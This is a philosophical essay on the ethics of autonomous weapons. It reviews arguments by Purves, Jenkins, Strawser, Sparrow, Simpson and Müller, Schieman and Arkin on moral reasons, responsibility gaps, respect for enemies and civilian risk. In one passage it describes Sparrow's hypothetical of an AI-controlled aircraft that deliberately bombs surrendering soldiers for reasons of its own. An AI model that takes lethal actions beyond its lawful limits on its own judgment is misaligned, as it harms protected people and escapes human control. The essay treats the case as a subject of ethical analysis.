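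Skerker and colleagues reply that no international authority can settle which side is just, so soldiers could not be expected to agree to a rule that lets only the just side fight. The lack of an authority is a good reason for laws that treat both sides alike, but McMahan can accept such laws and still deny that they describe soldiers' moral rights.

The 2020 paper could still achieve its main aim, which is to explain why so many people find killing by robots grotesque, because people who believe in the equality of combatants will feel that way whether or not the doctrine is true. One of the paper's three authors admits that he does not find death by robot worse than death by terrorist. But if the doctrine is false, this explanation doesn't give anyone a reason to keep robots out of war.

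Even someone who accepts the doctrine can doubt that the contract excludes machines. According to Skerker and colleagues, the rules of war should balance each army's military interests against the suffering they cause, and rules that do so benefit soldiers on both sides. If autonomous weapons recognized surrender more reliably than frightened nineteen-year-olds, soldiers on both sides would have good reason to accept a rule that let enemy officers use these weapons. They could agree to this just as a client can agree to let her accountant send her papers to another firm. The permission would belong to the officers, who can bear duties.

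Skerker and colleagues respond that when an autonomous weapon picks the target, the officer doesn't count as targeting anyone. That may be right, but he does send the weapon, and they don't show that soldiers couldn't permit him to send it. This seems to me the weakest step in their argument.

### Does the weapon decide anything?

Michael Robillard would reject the comparison between soldiers and machines. In *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, he argues that it is incoherent to think of a weapon as making genuine decisions without being responsible for them. In his view, the weapon is either a genuine agent or something like an institution, a set of procedures people drew up and put into physical form. He argues in *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong* (2017) that it makes no moral difference whether the procedures run as software or in an office building full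 of workers.

The right-reasons argument would fail whether an autonomous weapon is an institution or a genuine agent. If it is an institution, the reasons behind a killing are those of the people who designed and deployed it, and there is no other killer whose reasons could be missing. If it is a genuine agent, it can respond to moral reasons, so it can act for the right ones. It may also have rights, and making it fight our wars could then be seriously wrong. Robillard doubts that autonomous weapons are agents but concedes that machine learning might someday produce one that is.

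There seems to be a third option between his two, though. A police dog that gets loose in a crowd picks whom to bite, but the dog isn't morally responsible, and its handler didn't choose the victim. An AWS might likewise select a target without being responsible for the choice. Heller also denies that the weapons decide anything, and says they only carry out targeting rules that humans have given them. But he admits that nobody can know in advance every target a weapon will engage, and Schwarz and Renic doubt that programming such a weapon is the same as deciding in the moment to kill.

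Skerker and colleagues instead answer Robillard by arguing that soldiers have a reciprocal relationship with the enemies who use weapons, not with the engineers who design them. Otherwise, they say, a soldier could permissibly kill a retired engineer who had worked on an enemy aircraft 30 years before. They are right about the engineer, but Robillard only has to hold engineers responsible for what they built, not treat them as targets.

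### Can a machine act for moral reasons?

The capacity view, like the original argument, holds only if machines cannot act for moral reasons. In The Gradient, the philosopher Zac Cogley objects that the 2015 paper relies on an outdated picture of AI in which machines only follow rules that programmers wrote. A network that learns chess comes to choose its moves in response to considerations such as material advantage and the safety of its king. Cogley suggests training a weapon similarly, on battlefield recordings and simulations in which people have scored the possible actions as morally better or worse. He thought such weapons were a long way off but saw no obstacle in principle to building them.

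This objection is good against the anti-codifiability argument but weaker against the right-reasons argument, because a machine can be sensitive to a fact without treating it as a reason. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) describes machines that come closer to treating facts as reasons. They learn a set of normative reasons, derive obligations from them, and rank the obligations when they cannot meet them all. A skeptic will say that such a machine only represents reasons and does not appreciate them.

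Skerker and colleagues think that appreciating what a death takes from someone requires feeling. We must first have felt that our own lives matter to us, and usually also that we will die. A machine that can neither fear death nor enjoy life cannot appreciate that loss, however well it picks its targets.

Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, disagrees. She argues that a machine acts for a moral reason if it helps a stranger because it believes helping is right and wants to do what is right. Neither the belief nor the desire has to feel like anything, she argues, and believing that Switzerland is a country doesn't. People also understand the moral importance of experiences they have never had, such as being a refugee, and even of experiences they can't imagine, such as an octopus's suffering.

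However, those people have all felt something, and perhaps that allows them to understand the rest. Semler considers this reply and says that its defenders must explain why some feeling is necessary. She also admits that nothing that exists has moral understanding without consciousness, so her machine is speculative. I think she shows that Skerker and colleagues assume too much, but not that they are wrong.

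In *A Dilemma for Moral Deliberation in AI*, Jenkins and Purves (2016) worried about creating artificial agents to do our bidding if those agents have moral standing. If a machine must be conscious to act for moral reasons, any weapon that can do so might be one that nobody should send to war. Semler's unconscious agent might avoid this problem, since it may have no welfare to harm.

Philosophers now argue about language models in much the same terms. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that reasons do not guide a model's outputs, because the model maps inputs to probabilities and drawing one of the likely outputs at random is not a choice. *Against Coercion* (2026) holds that current models arguably respond to reasons already. It uses a lower standard, which requires only that an agent be able to recognize a sufficient reason to act otherwise in at least one alternative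 situation and act on it there.

Keshet's description of how models work doesn't show that they can't act for reasons. A neuroscientist could describe a soldier's brain as cells passing signals to one another, and the soldier would still have reasons. But the standard in *Against Coercion* looks too low for decisions to kill, since a system could meet it by responding to moral reasons occasionally while missing them most of the time.

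It is also unclear what evidence would settle the question. *Artificial Persons* (2026) argues that behavior alone cannot show whether a being acts for the right reasons or merely complies with them, and that the distinction may not make sense for a being without consciousness. Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, is more hopeful and proposes testable conditions for an AI's commitment to norms. If *Artificial Persons* is right, a flawless record in battle would not show that a weapon had killed for the right reasons.

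Purves, Jenkins and Strawser had narrower machines in mind. Someone who thinks that language models respond to reasons can still deny that a system trained only to tell rifles from crutches does. That position would be harder to defend if armies put more general systems in charge of their weapons. Armies may have good reason to do so, because a system that understands more about people should be better at recognizing when someone is trying to surrender.

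## How the argument compares with Sparrow's and Arkin's

Robert Sparrow's responsibility gap is probably the best-known philosophical objection to autonomous weapons. It concerns cases in which a machine does wrong and it would be unfair to hold anyone responsible. In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) imagines an aircraft, controlled by an advanced AI, that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and are trying to surrender. He supposes that the aircraft did not malfunction and had reasons of a sort. Perhaps guarding prisoners would have been too great a burden, or it wanted revenge for robots the enemy had destroyed. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime, and Sparrow asks whom we should try when the pilot is a machine.

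His argument goes roughly like this:

1. An army may use a weapon only if someone can justly bear responsibility for the deaths it causes.
2. The programmers of an AWS cannot, unless they were negligent.
3. The officer who sent it cannot, because she did not control its choices.
4. The machine cannot, because nobody can punish it.
5. There is no other candidate.
6. So it is wrong to use AWS in war.

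Sparrow thinks that accepting responsibility for killing someone is the least we owe an enemy, and that an army that kills without it treats people like vermin. The dead soldiers' relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why that person acted. Responsibility also matters in practice, because courts cannot prosecute war crimes if they cannot identify a culprit.

Sparrow argues that programmers aren't to blame if they warned the army that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong people, or if the weapon learns from experience and so makes choices they could neither predict nor control. He compares them to parents, whom we don't blame for what their children do after leaving home.

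The officer looks like a better candidate because armies already hold commanders responsible when artillery shells land off target, but Sparrow thinks that at some point it becomes unfair to blame her. If the machine really chooses its targets, which a shell doesn't, her orders influence what it does without determining it.

Sparrow argues that docking a machine's wages, locking it up or destroying it would be punishment only if the machine suffered in such a way that we would owe it compensation if it turned out to be innocent. A machine like that would be a person, so sending it to die in place of a human soldier would only replace one person's death with another's.

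Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who are independent enough that their commanders don't fully control them but too immature to answer for what they do. He admits that an army could decide to hold the commanding officer responsible anyway. He therefore concludes that the weapons are unfair either to the people they might kill or to the officer who takes the blame.

### If the machine never errs

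Purves, Jenkins and Strawser objected that Sparrow's argument about responsibility would lose its force if the machines became good enough. As Skerker and colleagues explain the objection, it is hard to see why anyone should worry about who would be responsible for a weapon's mistakes if it never makes any. The right-reasons argument avoids this problem, because a machine that killed only legitimate targets would still not kill them for the right reasons.

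The complaint works well against the case of the surrendering soldiers but less well against Sparrow's first premise, which covers enemies killed lawfully as well as victims of war crimes. Even a flawless weapon might kill thousands of enemy soldiers, and their families would still want to know who was responsible.

But Sparrow excused the officer because it would be unfair to punish her for something she didn't control. Nobody punishes officers for lawful killings, so it isn't unfair for her to accept responsibility for those. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser mention a similar "merit gap", in which there is nobody to praise when a machine does something admirable, and they find it much less worrying.

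Sparrow's remark that relatives are entitled to know the killer's reasons brings him close to the right-reasons argument, but it is hard to apply that argument and his own argument about a responsibility gap to the same weapon. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser are concerned with machines that act for no reasons. Sparrow thinks that when something with little or no autonomy contributes to a death, any responsibility belongs to whoever put it there, so there is no gap. The gap opens only when machines have internal states that function as goals, and it is less obvious that such machines act for no reasons. A weapon open to both objections would have to be something like the Sociopathic Soldier, with goals of its own but no grasp of why a human life matters. Such a weapon would be much more advanced than the narrow systems Purves, Jenkins and Strawser describe.

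### Commanders, bridges and child soldiers

Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, deny that AWS would create Sparrow's responsibility gap. They start from his comparison of AWS to child soldiers. The Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed children in and around Uganda for decades, and Simpson and Müller hold its leader, Joseph Kony, and his adult lieutenants clearly responsible for the people those children killed. They argue that giving a child a weapon is negligent, just as it is negligent to let a learner driver take the car out alone, even if he is almost competent.

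This is convincing about weapons that an army should never have deployed. But suppose a weapon passes every reasonable test and then kills a family. Deploying it wasn't negligent, so the comparison with the learner driver doesn't help. Simpson and Müller accept that there may be nobody to blame in such a case, and argue that we already tolerate such cases. Engineers build a bridge to withstand certain loads and floods. If a once-in-300-years flood destroys it, the deaths may be nobody's fault, because the money for a stronger bridge could have done more good elsewhere.

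Simpson and Müller call the reliability that a system ought to have its tolerance level. For an AWS, they suggest, it might allow one attack on a non-combatant for every 100 on combatants. They set two conditions:

- The risk to the other side's civilians must be lower than it would be from an all-human army.
- That risk must also be as low as the technology allows.

These conditions are meant to prevent a rich country from protecting its soldiers by shifting the danger onto foreign civilians. Simpson and Müller compare the civilians to villagers living below a new dam. The villagers face a new risk, that the dam could burst, but they are still better off if the dam makes them less likely to drown overall.

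That seems right for civilians. But the right-reasons argument also applies to the killing of enemy soldiers, which neither condition covers. A weapon could meet both of Simpson and Müller's conditions, and the argument would still apply to it.

In *The Soldier's Share*, Schieman relies on how armies already assign blame. A commander can be responsible for what her soldiers do if she should have known they would do it. Schieman's main example is Steven Green, an American private in Iraq. Green and three other soldiers planned and carried out the rape of a fourteen-year-old girl, and murdered her, her parents and her six-year-old sister. The army had waived its usual standards to let Green enlist despite his criminal record. Before the murders, he told a psychiatrist, a chaplain and his battalion commander that he wanted to kill Iraqis. Schieman thinks Green's superiors share the blame because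 they left him in a position to commit the crimes, but that this does not reduce Green's own guilt.

In the late 1970s the US Navy introduced Captor, an undersea mine that launched a homing torpedo when it detected a sound like that of a Soviet submarine. The officers who used it were responsible for choosing places and times that kept the risk to civilian ships low. Schieman would hold officers who use autonomous weapons responsible in a similar way. Sparrow would say that it is unfair to blame officers for the choices of more sophisticated machines. Schieman replies that they should be held responsible even if that is unfair.

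However, Green's superiors had plenty of warning. A weapon that gives none is a harder case for Schieman. Officers who agree to command such weapons could perhaps also agree to take the blame. Such an agreement might justify dismissing an officer after a massacre she couldn't have foreseen, but it would hardly justify sending her to prison.

Green was openly racist and had antisocial personality disorder, so his case also gives reason to doubt that men like the Racist Soldier and the Sociopathic Soldier would follow the rules of war.

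### Respect for enemies

In 2016 Sparrow made a second objection, which does apply to flawless machines. It draws on Thomas Nagel's idea that whatever we do to people in war must be aimed at them as persons. Sparrow takes this to mean that attackers must acknowledge whatever makes their targets liable to attack. He thought this acknowledgement was missing when an AWS attacks, because "there is no one who decides" whether the target should live or die (quoted in Jenkins and Purves, *Robots and Respect*, 2016).

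Sparrow saw a difficulty with this. Unless the machine is a moral agent, we can treat it as a tool and say the officer who launched it did the killing. So he argued that using such a tool might be disrespectful in itself. What counts as respect depends partly on convention, and he took public hostility to killer robots as evidence that most people would consider it an insult to be killed by one. Mutilating an enemy's corpse causes no suffering, but it is still a war crime because of the contempt it expresses.

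Jenkins and Purves replied that autonomous weapons are no different from accepted weapons in this way. An officer who fires a cruise missile at a distant headquarters usually doesn't know who is inside. They also suggested that sending autonomous weapons is consistent with respect if it would be permissible to send soldiers but the weapons would kill fewer civilians.

In his rejoinder, *Robots as "Evil Means"?*, Sparrow (2016) defended the idea that some weapons are *mala in se*, or evil in themselves. According to Skerker and colleagues, he thinks AWS are evil because they fail to acknowledge the humanity of their targets and make war more horrible. He doesn't think danger to civilians fully explains why a weapon is evil in itself, since an army can fence off and mark a minefield around a base. Cruelty doesn't fully explain it either, because accepted weapons also cause terrible suffering.

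Skerker and colleagues were not convinced by Sparrow's argument, pointing out that poison gas, napalm and starvation are cruel to their victims in a way that AWS need not be. But Sparrow's example of the corpse shows that cruelty can't be the only thing that makes a means of war evil. A bigger problem for Sparrow is that conventions change. If people got used to robots in battle, sending one might no longer express contempt, but the right-reasons objection would be unaffected.

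Sparrow thinks only the most hardline deontologists believe that nothing could ever justify using an evil weapon, and he doesn't make that claim himself. He does think that using such a weapon is "a moral tragedy even if it saves lives". His position is close to the idea of a pro tanto reason.

### Were Jenkins and Purves consistent?

Jenkins and Purves argued in 2015 that there is a standing reason against AWS, and a year later they defended AWS against Sparrow. The two positions are compatible, because people can reject a bad argument for a conclusion they accept, and someone who thinks there is a reason against AWS can still favor using them when they would save enough civilians. They presumably saw no conflict, since they cite the 2015 paper in three of the later paper's notes.

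The two papers are in tension because the right-reasons argument needs the machine to decide whom to kill, while the easiest reply to Sparrow is that the officer decides. The 2015 paper distinguished a smart landmine from an ordinary one by saying that only the smart mine chooses whom to kill. If that difference matters, Sparrow has a point when he distinguishes AWS from cruise missiles, since a person chose the missile's target. If it doesn't matter, and the officer kills with an AWS just as she would with a missile, then she is the killer and may have excellent reasons.

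Jenkins and Purves could say that the machine's choice matters to whether someone kills for the right reasons but not to whether anyone shows disrespect. That position is possible, but they would need to explain it, because the 2015 paper used the same essay by Nagel to support its premise about reasons.

Jenkins and Purves seem to have changed their minds about machine judgment. The anti-codifiability argument depends on machines being unable to match human moral judgment, but in a note to their 2016 reply they wrote that progress in machine learning had made worries about machine "understanding" moot. They cited AlphaGo, which had just beaten one of the world's best Go players, and Watson, which had beaten human champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* Whether or not these systems understood what they were doing, they outperformed people. This undermines the anti-codifiability argument but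 not the right-reasons argument.

By 2020 Jenkins and Purves had moved closer to Sparrow. Writing with Skerker, they agreed with Sparrow that it is a moral problem if a weapon cannot acknowledge the humanity of its targets, and they thought their new view about the capacity to act for moral reasons also supported Sparrow's objections.

### Arkin's case for the machines

The roboticist Ronald Arkin argues for autonomous weapons on humanitarian grounds. In *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009), he says the machines don't have to be perfect, only better than human soldiers at following the laws of war, which he doesn't consider a very high standard. Soldiers get tired, panic, see what they expect to see, and take revenge for dead friends. A robot doesn't need to protect itself, so it can wait to be sure that a man in a doorway is armed, even if he might shoot first. It may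 also have better sensors.

Arkin proposed an "ethical governor", software that would check each planned attack against the laws of war and the army's rules of engagement, and block any attack that broke them. The anti-codifiability argument, if it works, is a serious objection to this proposal, because the governor relies on written rules.

For evidence about human soldiers, Arkin relied on a survey by the US Army's Mental Health Advisory Team IV. In 2006 the team gave anonymous questionnaires to 1,320 soldiers and 447 marines serving in Iraq. The results included these:

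| Answer | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that troops should treat non-combatants with dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| Agreed that troops should treat all non-combatants as insurgents | 17% | 17% |
| Would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent non-combatant | 55% | 40% |

More than a third of each group thought that torture should be allowed to save a comrade's life. About 10 percent admitted mistreating non-combatants, which included hitting or kicking them and damaging their property unnecessarily. Troops with high levels of anger were about twice as likely to have done so as those with low levels.

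These figures are alarming, and they support Arkin's low opinion of how people behave in war, but they don't show that machines would behave better. They are also very little evidence of why soldiers kill, because the team asked about attitudes and mistreatment, not reasons for shooting. A marine who despises Iraqis may still shoot only to protect his friends from people who are firing at them. So we can't use the survey to work out what share of killings in war are done for the wrong reasons.

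Sparrow thinks that doing better than soldiers is the wrong standard for autonomous weapons. He argues that we can demand that soldiers never deliberately attack civilians, because they are free not to, but that it makes no sense to demand anything of a machine. Jenkins and Purves reply that this difference matters only if it creates a responsibility gap. They think it might even count in the machines' favor, because societies often exploit soldiers by leaving them with the moral responsibility for killing.

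### How many lives?

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser agree with Arkin that machines might make fewer mistakes than soldiers, and they accept that this could outweigh their objection that machines cannot act for the right reasons. They disagree with him about whether anything still counts against using machines whose effects are as good as those of soldiers.

Suppose an army has to capture a town and expects to kill 200 enemy soldiers and 20 civilians whether it sends troops or AWS. If we ignore the army's own losses for now, Arkin's argument gives no reason to prefer either. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser would have the army send troops, since AWS would kill without the right reasons and have no advantage to make up for it. Simpson and Müller would also rule out AWS, because using them would not make civilians any safer.

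Now suppose the machines would kill only five civilians. Arkin would send them, and so would Simpson and Müller if five were the lowest number the technology allowed. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser would probably agree, but they don't say how much better than soldiers the machines would have to be.

Whether the army should use the machines depends on how bad it is to kill a combatant without the right reasons. If each such killing were a hundredth as bad as a civilian's death, 200 of them would be as bad as two civilian deaths, and saving 15 civilians would easily justify using the machines. If each were a tenth as bad, 200 would be as bad as 20 civilian deaths, and the army ought to send its troops even though 15 more civilians would die. Using the machines is better only if each killing is less than 0.075 times as bad as a civilian's death. Most people would find it appalling to let 15 more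 civilians die so that combatants are killed for the right reasons, which suggests that the objection to each killing is quite weak or that such objections don't simply add up.

The army's own losses make the right-reasons argument harder to defend. Some of the troops sent to capture the town would probably die, so there would be a strong reason to use machines instead, even if they killed just as many civilians. Strawser argued in 2010 that commanders should not expose their soldiers to unnecessary risk, and the 2015 paper describes arguments of this kind for autonomous weapons as compelling. If ten soldiers would die in the attack, the right-reasons objection would have to outweigh those ten deaths to justify not using the machines.
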